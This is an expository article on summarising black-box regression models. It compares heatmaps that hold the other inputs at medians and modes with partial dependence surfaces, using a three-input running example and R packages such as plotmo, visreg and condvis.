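# Variable importance scores and response surfaces for black-box regression models

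## Fitted regression models, interactions and the two kinds of summary

A regression model predicts a number from a set of inputs, such as tomorrow's ozone level from today's weather, or a driver's expected insurance claims from the age and make of the car. Statisticians train a model on past cases, each with its input values and the outcome that followed, using a learning algorithm to find a rule that predicts the outcome closely from the inputs. The trained rule, called the regressor, returns a prediction for any setting of the inputs, including settings that never occurred.

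Some regression models are small enough to interpret directly. A linear regression on four inputs has a constant and four slopes, and each slope is the change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit. Larger models can't be read this way. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) describes how the common ones work. A random forest draws many random samples of the rows, grows a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no splits that ends in a prediction) on each, and combines the trees, typically 100 to 1,000 of them. For a numerical outcome, it averages their predictions. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, choosing each to improve the fit of the sum so far. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of learned weights and non-linear steps. Efron trained one with 780,736 parameters on gene readings from a study of 102 men.

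People call such models black boxes because a single prediction may involve millions of multiplications, which no one can follow from input to output. The name is slightly inaccurate, since anyone with the model file can look up every weight and split.

Analysts therefore study the model from outside, by changing inputs and recording predictions, and summarise the results in two ways. An importance score gives each input one number for its influence. An effect plot, often a heatmap, shows the prediction over one or two inputs, with the others held fixed or averaged over. Molnar defines the usual terms for these methods in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning. A post hoc method is applied after training, and a model-agnostic method needs only predictions, so it works on a forest or a network. A global method describes the model's behaviour across a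 whole dataset, while a local method explains a single prediction. Zhang and Apley (2023), in *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, object that a score does not show how an input affects the prediction, and that a plot of two inputs with the others fixed oversimplifies the model.

### The true function and the fitted model

Much confusion comes from mixing up the true function and the fitted model. The true function, f, gives the expected outcome at each setting of the inputs and is usually unknown outside simulations. In the traditional view, which Efron calls "surface plus noise", the truth is a smooth surface, such as Newton's law that acceleration equals force divided by mass, and the data are points scattered around it. The fitted model, f̂, is the trained regressor that approximates f. Scores and heatmaps are computed from f̂, so they describe f only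 to the extent that f̂ resembles it. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, "and not about nature's mechanism." He was attacking simple parametric models, but the warning also applies to a forest.

The standard check on the resemblance is held-out data, rows that the analyst keeps away from training and uses only for scoring. A flexible model can all but memorise its training rows. On the gene data, Efron's boosted model had no errors left on its training half after 86 steps, yet after 400 steps it still misjudged two of the 51 men in the other half. For numerical outcomes the usual score is R²:

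R² = 1 − Σ(y − f̂(x))² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the observed outcome and ȳ is its mean. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that predicts no better than the mean has an R² of 0. Training-set R² overstates how well models with many parameters predict new data, so the held-out R² is the one to report.

Even that figure is an imprecise measure of the distance between f̂ and f, because the noise in the outcomes counts against every model equally. Friedman and Popescu (2008) give an example in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. They simulated 5,000 rows with 100 inputs, only eight of which mattered, and fitted one model that allowed interactions and another that did not. They scored each by its average absolute error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the median. On fresh noisy data, the model with interactions scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.61. Against the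 known true function, they scored 0.18 and 0.43, so the model without interactions was more than twice as far from the truth. With real data, only the first pair of scores would have been available.

### From designed experiments to observational data

Pictures of an outcome over two inputs are older than any of these models. Engineers call them response surfaces, and the usual starting point is Box and Wilson (1951), in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, the work of a statistician and a chemist looking for the best operating conditions in chemical investigations. (Some trace the idea to response curves of the 1930s, as Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986) note in *Response Surface Methodology*.) The experimenter chose the settings of the variables, ran the process at each one, measured the result and fitted a polynomial. The second-order version is

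y ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

with one coefficient for each product of two inputs. A popular plan for three variables, the central composite design, places eight runs at the corners of a cube, six along its axes and several at the centre. Industrial results often came back within days or hours, so each round of runs could guide the next.

Box and Hunter (1957), in *Multi-Factor Experimental Designs for Exploring Response Surfaces*, assumed only that a polynomial would represent the true function adequately within a limited region of interest. Box also used "response surface" for the unknown true relationship in *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*. Zhang and Apley now apply the term to any black-box function, including a fitted model, so it can refer to either the true function f or the fitted function f̂.

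Breiman describes a 1970s project that used the same tools outside the laboratory, to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather measurements, none of them set by an experimenter. The team ran large linear regressions on five years of data, added quadratic and interaction terms, and tested on the last two years. The project failed because the false-alarm rate was too high. Flexible models later replaced the polynomial. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced gradient boosting of regression trees, along with tools for interpreting the fitted model.

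In observational data the inputs are usually dependent, meaning that the value of one changes which values of another are likely. Hot days, for example, tend to be sunny. A heatmap of the fitted model still covers every combination of temperature and sunlight, including hot, dark days. In corners of the heatmap with little or no data, the model is extrapolating, and the colour depends more on the algorithm than on any measurement. Box and Wilson's successors deliberately placed experimental runs in the corners, so their response surfaces had data there.

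In a second-order polynomial, fixing x3 at a new value tilts or shifts the surface over x1 and x2 but doesn't change the coefficient β₁₂, so every slice shows the same interaction between the two. A forest has no such constraint, and its x1-x2 interaction may be strong at one value of x3 and absent at another. A heatmap with the other inputs held at one setting is therefore a reasonable summary of the polynomial, but for a forest it shows only one slice, and the others may look different.

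Even a perfect f̂ may not show the effect of changing an input. Suppose doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, and the records omit how sick each patient was. The expected outcome may then worsen as the dose rises even if the drug helps, and f̂ would reproduce that pattern. Box's remedy, in a 1966 remark quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations*, was that finding out what happens when one interferes with a system requires interfering with it.

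### What an interaction is

Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the outcome depends on the value of the other. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with two small tables that differ in one cell.

| | Additive: x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | Effect of x2 | One cell changed: x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | Effect of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
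| x1 = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
| x1 = 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 70 | **130** | **+60** |

In the left table, raising x2 adds 20 in every row, so each cell is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. This is what additive means. An additive relationship need not be linear, and here the steps down the x1 column are 10 and then 20. The right table is not additive, because no choice of row and column numbers reproduces it.

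For numerical inputs, Friedman and Popescu say that a function F has an interaction between xⱼ and xₖ if the expected square of ∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ is greater than zero. Three inputs interact jointly if the same holds for the third-order derivative with respect to all three. For categorical inputs, differences replace derivatives. Newton's surface has an interaction between force and mass, since extra force accelerates a light object more than a heavy one.

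The definition applies separately to f and f̂, so two inputs can interact in one but not the other. Training fits noise as well as signal, so, as Gao and Sun observe, almost any pair of inputs will show at least a slight interaction in f̂, including pairs that have none in the data. Correlated inputs can also produce interactions in f̂ that are absent from f. If the outcome follows a curve in x1 alone, and x2 nearly duplicates x1, a model can fit that curve with joint splits on x1 and x2 and predict just as well. Friedman and Popescu call these interactions spurious and warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial ones.

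### Splitting a function into parts

Any function of several inputs can be written as a sum: a constant, a main effect for each input, a term for each pair, a term for each triple, and so on up to one term for all inputs together. With ten inputs that makes 1,024 terms, 45 of them pairs and 120 of them triples. The standard version is the functional ANOVA, after "analysis of variance". Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit the classical result for independent inputs to Hoeffding in 1948. Writing E for an average over the inputs not named, the first terms are:

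- f₀ = E[f], the overall mean
- fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀, the main effect of xᵢ
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀, the pair effect

Each later term follows the same pattern: average over everything outside the group, then subtract all the smaller terms inside it.

If all six cells of the changed table are equally likely, the row means are 110, 100 and 100, the column means are 86.7 and 120, and the overall mean is 103.3. Subtracting the row and column means from each cell and adding back the overall mean gives the pair effect, which is +6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and +13.3 in the third. Changing one cell has therefore given all six a nonzero pair effect. It has also changed the main effects, since x1 = 2 and x1 = 3 now have the same mean, whereas their means differed by 20 in the additive table.

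Some such rule is necessary because amounts can move between a pair effect and the main effects without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* with two yes-or-no inputs. AND equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR equals 1 when at least one is. Under equal weights, the two functions have identical main effects, and their pair effects are checkerboard patterns that differ only in sign, even though AND and OR look like different kinds of interaction. Other rules include the anchored split, which *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) discusses alongside the ANOVA and which measures each effect from one chosen baseline point instead of averaging.

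When the inputs are independent, the averaging formulas are correct and the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Both properties fail when the inputs are dependent. For example, if f equals x1 and x2 is a near copy of x1, the average of f at a given x2 varies with x2, so the formula gives x2 a main effect that f does not contain.

The generalized functional ANOVA allows for dependent inputs by requiring only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own inputs, so two main effects can still correlate with each other. For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues require a density bounded away from zero over the whole box, so that every combination of values can occur. For categorical inputs with many empty combinations, the split need not be unique, according to *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs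 Models* (2026). Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, dispute the goal of uncorrelated main effects. They argue that when inputs are dependent, a split with this property cannot return x1 and x2 as the main effects, even where those are the right ones.

### A running example

One small function will serve to compare the methods. It has three independent inputs. Two of them, x1 and x2, are uniform on [−1, 1]. The third, x3, is a switch that equals 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The true function is

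f = x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3

When the switch is off, f is x1. When it is on, f is x1·(1 + 4·x2), so the slope in x1 ranges from −3 to 5 depending on x2.

The mean of f is zero. Averaging over x2 and x3 leaves x1, which is the first main effect. Averaging over x3 alone replaces the switch by 0.4 and leaves x1 + 1.6·x1·x2, so the pair effect of x1 and x2 is 1.6·x1·x2. The remainder is the three-way term. A uniform variable on [−1, 1] has variance 1/3, the product x1·x2 has variance 1/9, and x3 has variance 0.24, which gives:

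| Term | Formula | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | x1 | 0.333 | 32% |
| x1-x2 pair | 1.6·x1·x2 | 0.284 | 27% |
| x1-x2-x3 | 4·x1·x2·(x3 − 0.4) | 0.427 | 41% |
| Total | f | 1.044 | 100% |

All other terms are zero. Even with noise-free outcomes, the best purely additive model reaches an R² of 0.32, and the best model with main effects and pairwise interactions reaches 0.59. Such models fit most real cases better than this example, at least if the datasets that Ferrere and colleagues tried are typical. On those datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in the model's output.

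A variable can affect the prediction, and two variables can interact, even when their own term in the split is zero. The main effect of x2 is zero, but x2 takes part in terms that account for 68% of the variance. The x1-x3 pair term is also zero, but x1 and x3 interact by Friedman and Popescu's definition, because flipping the switch x3 changes the slope in x1 by 4·x2. That change is positive for half the values of x2 and negative for the other half, and it averages to zero.

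The shares also depend on how the inputs vary. If x2 were uniform on [0, 1] instead, the main effect of x1 would be 1.8·x1, with the formula for f unchanged.

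## Heatmaps with the other inputs held at medians and modes

The most direct way to plot a fitted model f̂ with many inputs is to compute its predictions over a grid of two inputs, with every other input fixed at one value, and show them as a heatmap or contour plot. This plot is called a conditioned surface. The fixed settings, or held values, usually come from the training data, with the median used for each numerical input and the mode, or most common level, for each categorical input.

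### The procedure and its cost

1. Choose the two inputs to display, xⱼ and xₖ.
2. Lay a grid over them, for example 20 evenly spaced values of each, from its smallest to its largest value in the training data.
3. Compute the median or mode of every other input. Call this list of held values u.
4. For each cell of the grid, build an artificial row with the cell's values of xⱼ and xₖ and the values u everywhere else, and run the model on it.
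5. Colour the cell by the prediction.

The heatmap plots f̂(xⱼ, xₖ, u) as xⱼ and xₖ vary and u stays fixed. Contour lines or a 3D surface would show the same values.

This kind of heatmap needs one prediction per cell, so a 20 × 20 grid takes 400 predictions regardless of the size of the training data. Partial dependence averages over the other inputs instead of fixing them, and normally needs one prediction per cell for every row of data. With 5,000 rows, the same grid would need 2 million predictions.

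None of the five steps uses an observed outcome, so the heatmap looks equally crisp for a good model and a bad one. Minitab's *Interpret the key results for Contour Plot* notes that its own plots don't use observed outcomes either.

### Software defaults

The R packages plotmo and visreg draw these surfaces for almost any model that can return predictions. *Plotting regression surfaces with plotmo* (Milborrow, 2026) documents the first, and *Visualization of Regression Models Using visreg* (Breheny and Burchett, 2017) documents the second. The commercial statistics program Minitab offers similar plots, and its *Specify the settings for Contour Plot* lists different values at which to hold the other inputs.

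| Program | Numerical inputs held at | Categorical inputs held at | Pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| plotmo | median | most common level | depends on the model; six for a random forest |
| visreg | median | most common level | the pair the user names |
| Minitab | mean | lowest number, or first name in the alphabet | one chosen pair, or all pairs of continuous inputs |

An analyst who switches programs may therefore get a different heatmap from the same model. Minitab's rule for categories is the odder one, since the first level alphabetically may be the rarest. In Minitab's *Example of Contour Plot with a regression model*, an engineer plots heat flux in a solar energy test against the positions of the east and south focal points, with the north focal point held at about 16.7. According to the guide, a different hold value would change the contours, "sometimes drastically."

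With n continuous inputs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, as Minitab's *Enter your data for Contour Plot* notes, so 20 inputs make 190 heatmaps. To keep the page readable, plotmo ranks a random forest's inputs by importance and draws only the pairs among the top four. But an input can rank high without interacting with anything, and two inputs that interact mainly with each other may rank fifth and sixth. For a single decision tree, plotmo instead picks pairs of inputs that appear in a split and in the split directly below it, which is a better clue to an interaction. The all2 option makes it draw every pair.

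Some smaller defaults also affect the heatmap. According to the R Project's help page, plotmo draws a 3D surface unless the user asks for a heatmap, and its default 20 × 20 grid is sometimes too coarse for a heatmap. The equivalent function in visreg has a default resolution of 99, according to R Documentation's *Visualization of regression functions for two variables*, which means 9,801 predictions if that applies to both axes. When plotmo sets its scale, it ignores predictions that lie more than 50% beyond the range of the observed outcomes. These predictions leave blank holes in a heatmap, which users sometimes mistake for a bug.

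People who tune learning algorithms hold the other inputs at the best setting found instead of at medians and modes. Here the inputs are hyperparameters, the settings an analyst fixes before training, such as the number of trees, and the outcome is the trained model's score on held-out data. Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *EXATUNE*, scored every combination on a grid of hyperparameter values and drew a curve for each hyperparameter with all the others at their optimal values. (Their heatmaps aggregate over the other hyperparameters instead.) Holding at the optimum makes sense for someone who plans to use it, but the optimum may be unusual, in which case the curves show little about the rest of the grid. For a boosted-tree model of gestational diabetes, fewer than one in 1,000 of the 4,862 combinations had a score that fell short of the best by no more than 5% of the score range.

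### The case for a single slice

The heatmap takes little compute, which is especially useful for a slow model, but its exactness is a greater advantage. Each cell is the model's prediction for a case that the analyst can write down in full, so a reader who doubts a colour can check it by running the model once on that row. The heatmap involves no averaging, and its only assumption about typical values of the other inputs is the choice of u.

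The method also works like a familiar kind of experiment. A chemist who wants to know how temperature and pressure affect yield varies them while keeping the catalyst and stirring speed fixed. A conditioned surface shows the result of doing the same with f̂. It is particularly useful for decisions about a single case. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, mention a salesperson negotiating a motor insurance policy, who cares about the inputs a customer can change, such as the engine size or the voluntary excess (the part of a claim that the customer agrees to pay). Age and claims history can't change, so a surface that holds them at this customer's values is more relevant than an average over other customers.

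Milborrow, who added partial dependence to plotmo in 2016 but kept medians as the default, compares the two on artificial data. Two inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the outcome is

- y = x1 when x2 is above 0.7
- y = 1 − x1 when x2 is between 0.4 and 0.7
- y = ½·sin(π·x1) when x2 is below 0.4

The first rule gives a rising line, the second a falling line and the third a hump. Milborrow trained a random forest on 5,000 such rows. With x2 at its median of 0.5, the slice is the falling line. The partial dependence curve averages over the other inputs, so the rising and falling lines cancel and only the hump remains. For the true function, that average is 0.3 + 0.2·sin(π·x1).

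Neither curve is a good summary. The falling line is wrong for 70% of the values of x2. The averaged hump uses every row, but no value of x2 produces it. Milborrow concedes that partial dependence includes more overall information, but argues that with a slice "it's easier to understand in principle what the graph doesn't show." Here, a reader knows that the slice holds x2 at 0.5 and leaves out every other value.

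That argument is sound as long as the held values are shown with the heatmap. By default, plotmo prints them as a message when it draws the plot, and a heatmap pasted into a slide without them loses its main advantage. Even when the values are shown, the reader can't tell from the heatmap whether the surface would look much different at other values.

### When one slice is enough

The omission is harmless under a condition that is easy to derive. Write s for the displayed pair and c for all the held inputs together. Suppose that neither displayed input interacts with any held input in f̂. Then the fitted model splits into two parts:

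f̂(s, c) = g(s) + h(c)

The function g can be arbitrarily complicated and can include any interaction between the two displayed inputs. The slice at held values u is g(s) + h(u), and the slice at held values v is g(s) + h(v). The two differ by h(v) − h(u), which doesn't depend on s. Changing the held values therefore raises or lowers the whole heatmap by a constant without changing its shape.

Conversely, if every slice differs from the slice at u only by a constant k(v), then f̂(s, v) = f̂(s, u) + k(v), which is again a sum of a function of s and a function of v. So one slice gives the shape of the surface for every v exactly when the displayed pair has no interaction in f̂ with the held inputs. It also gives the height for every v only if the held inputs have no effect on f̂.

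Breheny and Burchett fitted a linear model without interactions to daily air-quality data, predicting ozone from solar radiation, wind and temperature. They plotted ozone against wind with temperature held at 50°F, 79°F (the median) and 100°F. The three lines have the same slope and differ only in height. The confidence band is wider at 50°F and 100°F because the data include few days near those temperatures.

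They then grouped the days into cool, mild and hot, and let wind interact with the group. In this model, wind has no effect on ozone on cool days, a moderate effect on mild days and a larger one on hot days. Most days are mild, so a default plot shows only the moderate effect. When a model contains such an interaction, visreg prints a warning with the levels at which it holds the other inputs. The warning is helpful, but it relies on the analyst having written the interaction into a formula, and a random forest has no such formula.

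The condition also depends on the scale of the plot. Breheny and Burchett fitted another model to the logarithm of ozone and converted its predictions back. If such a model is additive, changing the held values adds a constant to predicted log ozone, which multiplies predicted ozone by a constant. The slices are parallel on the log scale, but on the original scale a higher slice is also steeper.

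For flexible models the condition almost never holds exactly, since nearly every pair of inputs interacts slightly in f̂, as Gao and Sun observed. The size of the interaction matters, and an analyst can gauge it for one alternative setting v by drawing the heatmap at both u and v and subtracting one from the other. If the difference is constant across the heatmap, the choice between u and v affects only the height of the surface.

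### The running example at its mode

The running example violates the condition badly. Suppose a model has learned it perfectly, so that f̂ = f = x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3. The switch x3 is off in 60% of rows, so its mode is 0, and so is its median. The default heatmap of x1 and x2 is then f̂(x1, x2, 0) = x1. Its colour changes from left to right and not at all from bottom to top, and a reader would conclude that x2 is irrelevant. With the switch on, the surface is x1 + 4·x1·x2, and x2 decides whether the prediction rises or falls with x1. The corners of the two heatmaps show the difference:

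| x1 | x2 | Prediction at x3 = 0 | Prediction at x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The other two heatmaps also hide the interaction. With x2 held at its median of 0, the product term disappears from the heatmap for x1 and x3, leaving only x1, so the switch looks irrelevant there too. With x1 held at 0, the heatmap for x2 and x3 is a single colour. An analyst who drew all three default heatmaps would see only a straight-line effect of x1. This happens even though the model is perfect and every cell is correct, because the interaction is zero at the held values.

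The default x1-x2 heatmap also hides the part of the surface where the prediction varies more. The prediction has a variance of 0.33 with the switch off and 2.11 with it on, so the 40% of rows with the switch on account for 81% of the total variance. Using the heatmap as a prediction rule for all rows would give an R² of 0.32, no better than the best additive model.

The mode can also change from sample to sample. If the switch were on in 51% of rows instead of 40%, the default heatmap would show the other surface, even though the formula is the same. Two analysts with slightly different samples could publish contradictory heatmaps of the same function.

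If the switch were stored as an ordinary number, Minitab's rule would hold it at its mean, 0.4, and give a third heatmap, f = x1 + 1.6·x1·x2. This equals the average surface only because f is linear in x3. A tree that splits the switch at 0.5 would treat 0.4 as off and return x1.

### Held points that match no row

So far the held point has at least been a possible one. Medians and modes give no guarantee of that, because the software computes them one column at a time. The clearest failure involves one-hot columns, which replace a categorical input by one yes-or-no column per category. Suppose a third of houses have gas heating, a third oil and a third electric:

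| | Gas column | Oil column | Electric column |
|---|---|---|---|
| House with gas | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House with oil | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| House with electric | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mode (and median) of the column | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If heating type has three equally common categories and each gets its own 0/1 column, each column is 0 in two thirds of the rows and so has mode 0. Holding all three columns at their modes gives a house with no heating type, so the whole heatmap describes a case that can't occur. This happens whenever no category covers at least half of the rows.

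The model still returns a prediction for a house whose gas, oil and electric indicators are all zero. In a tree that splits on gas and then on oil, the house takes the "no" branch both times and ends up in the leaf for electric houses. In a tree that splits on electric and then on oil, it ends up in the gas leaf. A forest averages many such trees, so the heatmap shows a blend of heating types in arbitrary proportions.

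Numerical columns can conflict in the same way. If a dataset contains height, weight and body mass index (weight divided by height squared), the median index will rarely equal the index calculated from the median weight and median height.

Keeping the category in one column solves the first problem, since the mode is then a real category. Holding the other inputs at the values of a real row solves both. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan, 2021) describes the R package condvis2, which starts at the medoid, the row with the smallest total distance to the other rows. To compute these distances, the package standardises numerical inputs and uses a mixed measure when some inputs are categories. However, the medoid is only one setting, and in the running example it would probably have the switch off.

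### Several slices, coplots and trellis displays

In the running example, two heatmaps of x1 and x2, one for each position of the switch, show f completely. Milborrow recommends looping over chosen held values to make such plots, and Breheny and Burchett give code for two surfaces of wind and temperature, one with solar radiation at 100 and one at 300. O'Reilly's *Contour Plots and Response Surface Plots*, an extract from a Minitab textbook, shows contour plots of an industrial process at the low, middle and high levels of the third factor. The panels need a common colour scale, because otherwise a change in height disappears and a change in shape is hard to judge.

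Showing a heatmap for every combination of three levels of each held input soon takes too many panels: 3 with one held input, 9 with two and 729 with six. Zhang and Apley accept that such a series gives a fairly complete picture of a function of three inputs, but call it cumbersome for more inputs. Varying one held input at a time takes 13 panels for six held inputs, but it can miss an effect that appears only when two of them change together.

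A coplot, short for conditioning plot, shows y against x in a row of panels, each restricted to data in which a third variable lies within some interval. R Documentation's *Conditioning Plots* gives a default of six intervals with an overlap of 0.5, so neighbouring panels share about half their data. A second conditioning variable arranges the panels in a grid. Trellis displays generalise the idea to rows, columns and pages of panels, and each panel can hold almost any kind of plot, including a surface.

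A coplot of raw data groups real rows by interval, so a panel for a rare combination is visibly sparse or empty, whereas a slice through f̂ fixes an exact value and fills its panel with predictions even where data are scarce. The cross-section plots in visreg combine the two approaches. They draw the fitted curve for one input at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of another, and show each observation's residual in the panel nearest to it. Breheny and Burchett admit that there is no convenient way to add residuals or confidence intervals to their heatmaps.

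### Sliders, and data drawn over the heatmap

Interactive software replaces the many panels with a single heatmap and a control, such as a slider, for each held input. O'Connell and colleagues argue that sliders fail with many inputs, because most combinations of slider positions lie far from any data. Their package, condvis, shows scatterplots of the held inputs in pairs, and the user clicks on a point to set two held values at once. The scatterplot makes it harder to choose an empty region by accident. The package pairs inputs whose data fill only a small part of the rectangle formed by their ranges, since separate controls would be most misleading for those inputs.

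It also draws nearby observations on the slice. Almost no observation lies exactly on it, so the software needs a rule for "nearby". In condvis2, Hurley and colleagues compute the distance d between an observation's held inputs and the held point, and convert it to a similarity score:

similarity = max(0, 1 − d/σ)

By default, σ is 1, categories must match exactly, and d is the largest difference on any single numerical input, measured in standard deviations. An observation more than one standard deviation away on any held input is therefore not shown. Faded points would be hard to see on a heatmap, so observations with lower scores get smaller dots instead.

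A model of children's lung function by O'Connell and colleagues shows why overlaying the data helps. It predicts the volume of air a child can breathe out in one second from sex, age, height and smoking. In the raw data, smokers breathe out more air than non-smokers. At age 14 and a height of 67 inches, the model predicts slightly lower volumes for smokers, as one would expect, and nearby observations support it. At age 6 and 55 inches, it predicts higher volumes for smokers, but the data contain no six-year-old smokers, so this prediction is pure extrapolation. Without the overlaid data, the two slices would look equally trustworthy.

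The overlay also shows how few rows can lie near a single slice. Hurley and colleagues took two real datasets, on house sales and decathlon results, each with 2,000 rows and 15 numerical variables, and centred 30 slices on randomly chosen rows. On average, only 16 rows were near enough to appear on a slice of the house data, and 8 on a slice of the decathlon data. In simulated data with independent inputs, the average was about 1, the row at the centre. Slices at cluster centres averaged 34 rows on the house data and 23 on the decathlon data. The package therefore offers tours that step through such centres, and a tour of 30 slices came near more than a quarter of the rows in each real dataset.

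A tour can also visit the rows that the model predicts worst, where the surface is likely to mislead because the model fits poorly. With more than about 30 inputs, even condvis2 requires the user to select the important ones and leave the rest at their starting values, so the surfaces still show only one setting of the inputs left out.

Hurley and colleagues' best example uses daily bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012. They trained a random forest on weather and calendar inputs and drew heatmaps of predicted rentals over temperature and humidity, each for a non-holiday weekend day in good weather. In spring 2011, temperature affects predicted rentals but humidity has almost no effect. In spring 2012, predicted rentals are higher, especially on warm days. In autumn 2012, high humidity reduces them. The joint effect of temperature and humidity changes with the date, and Hurley and colleagues report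 the same pattern at other settings of the weather, weekend and holiday inputs.

These slices suggested a simpler model with a joint curve for temperature and humidity and an interaction between temperature and season. On the 40% of days kept out of training, the simpler model's typical error was 670 rentals, compared with 748 for the forest, although the forest had fitted the training days more closely (438 against 573). This is one dataset, and the slices were chosen by hand. But a single default heatmap would have shown only one season of one year, and the forest's partial dependence heatmap averages over all the dates, so it shows one humidity effect for the whole period.

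## Surfaces that average over the other inputs

An analyst can average the predictions over every setting of the undisplayed inputs that occurs in the data, instead of fixing those inputs at one setting. Friedman introduced this method in 2001, in the same paper as gradient boosting, and called the result partial dependence.

### Definition, algorithm and cost

Write s for the displayed input or pair of inputs and c for all the others. The partial dependence of f̂ on s is

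PD(s) = E[f̂(s, X_c)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f̂(s, cᵢ)

The expectation runs over the distribution of the other inputs, and cᵢ stands for their values in row i of a dataset with n rows. With one displayed input the result is a curve, and with two it is a surface. To draw the surface as a heatmap, the software goes through four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the two displayed inputs.
2. Take one cell of the grid and write its two values into every row of the data, leaving the other columns as they are.
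3. Run the model on all n altered rows, average the predictions and colour the cell by the average.
4. Repeat for every other cell.

For example, for a cell at 30°C and 40% humidity, every day in the dataset gets that temperature and humidity but keeps its own date, wind speed and weather. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) repeat the advice to place grid lines at quantiles of the data instead of at equal distances, which puts more lines where the data are dense.

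Each surface takes one prediction per row for every grid cell, so drawing all 190 pairs of 20 inputs on 20 × 20 grids with 5,000 rows would take 380 million predictions. The worked example in *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, part of the documentation of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a small dataset of 1,729 rows. Six one-input curves for a boosted-tree model took about 1 second, and two such curves plus one heatmap took 6.7 seconds.

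Averaging over a random sample of the rows takes less computation but adds some sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For tree models, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) describes a faster algorithm that is still exact. It passes the data through each tree once, stores what it needs in the tree, and then looks up each cell. The work grows with the sum of cells and rows (5,400 for one such grid) instead of their product.

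Partial dependence usually differs from the average prediction among rows that really have the displayed values. The two are equal when the displayed inputs are independent of the rest, as *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) points out. When f̂ equals x1 and x2 is a near copy of x1, the average prediction among real rows rises with x2, but the partial dependence on x2 is correctly flat, because changing x2 alone never changes this model's prediction. *Function Trees* (2024) calls the method a compromise that treats the displayed inputs as independent of the others. Some of the altered rows may therefore be combinations that never occur, such as a dark day at 35°C, where the model extrapolates.

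### The case for averaging

Partial dependence needs only predictions, so it works for any model, and it uses every row of the data. It also recovers additive effects. If f̂(s, c) = g(s) + h(c), the average over c is g(s) plus the mean of h, so the surface is g shifted by a constant. The shift has no meaning of its own, and software often removes it by centring the surface at zero.

A conditioned surface recovers the shape of g just as well. Averaging helps when the displayed inputs interact with the others, because the result then depends on all the rows rather than on one held point. In the running example, raising the share of rows with the switch on from 40% to 51% changed the default slice from x1 to x1 + 4·x1·x2, but it changes the averaged surface only from x1 + 1.6·x1·x2 to x1 + 2.04·x1·x2. Averaging also avoids the house with no heating type, because it uses each row's complete set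 of undisplayed values.

The method works well in the scikit-learn example, which predicts hourly bike rentals with a boosted-tree model. Trained on one year of data, the model reaches an R² of 0.62 on the following year. The separate curves show rentals rising with temperature and falling with humidity, and the averaged heatmap shows that the two interact. Above about 20°C, the effect of humidity barely depends on temperature, while below 20°C rentals change continuously with both. When the model is not allowed to use interactions, its R² drops to 0.38 and the break at 20°C disappears from the heatmap.

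Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) note in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that Friedman originally argued that an averaged surface is a useful summary as long as the displayed inputs do not interact too strongly with the rest.

### The running example, averaged

In the running example, the averaged surface for x1 and x2 is x1 + 1.6·x1·x2. Unlike the default slice, it reveals that x1 and x2 interact. But it matches neither group of rows, as its corners show:

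| x1 | x2 | Switch off (60% of rows) | Switch on (40% of rows) | Averaged surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −5 | −2.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.6 |

In the second row of the table, the averaged surface is −0.6, although 60% of the data rows have a prediction of 1 and none has a prediction near −0.6.

When used to predict all rows, the averaged surface has an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.32 for the slice at the mode. Averaging cuts the mean squared error from 1.78 to 0.64 for rows with the switch on, but raises it from 0 to 0.28 for rows with the switch off, where the slice is exact.

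Someone with a single case, like the insurance salesperson, needs the slice at that case's values. A manager who must choose one setting of x1 and x2 for a whole fleet of machines, 40% of them with the switch on, needs the averaged surface, which gives the average prediction across the fleet. Neither surface is suitable for learning how x1 and x2 work together in the model, because that depends on the switch and neither heatmap shows the dependence.

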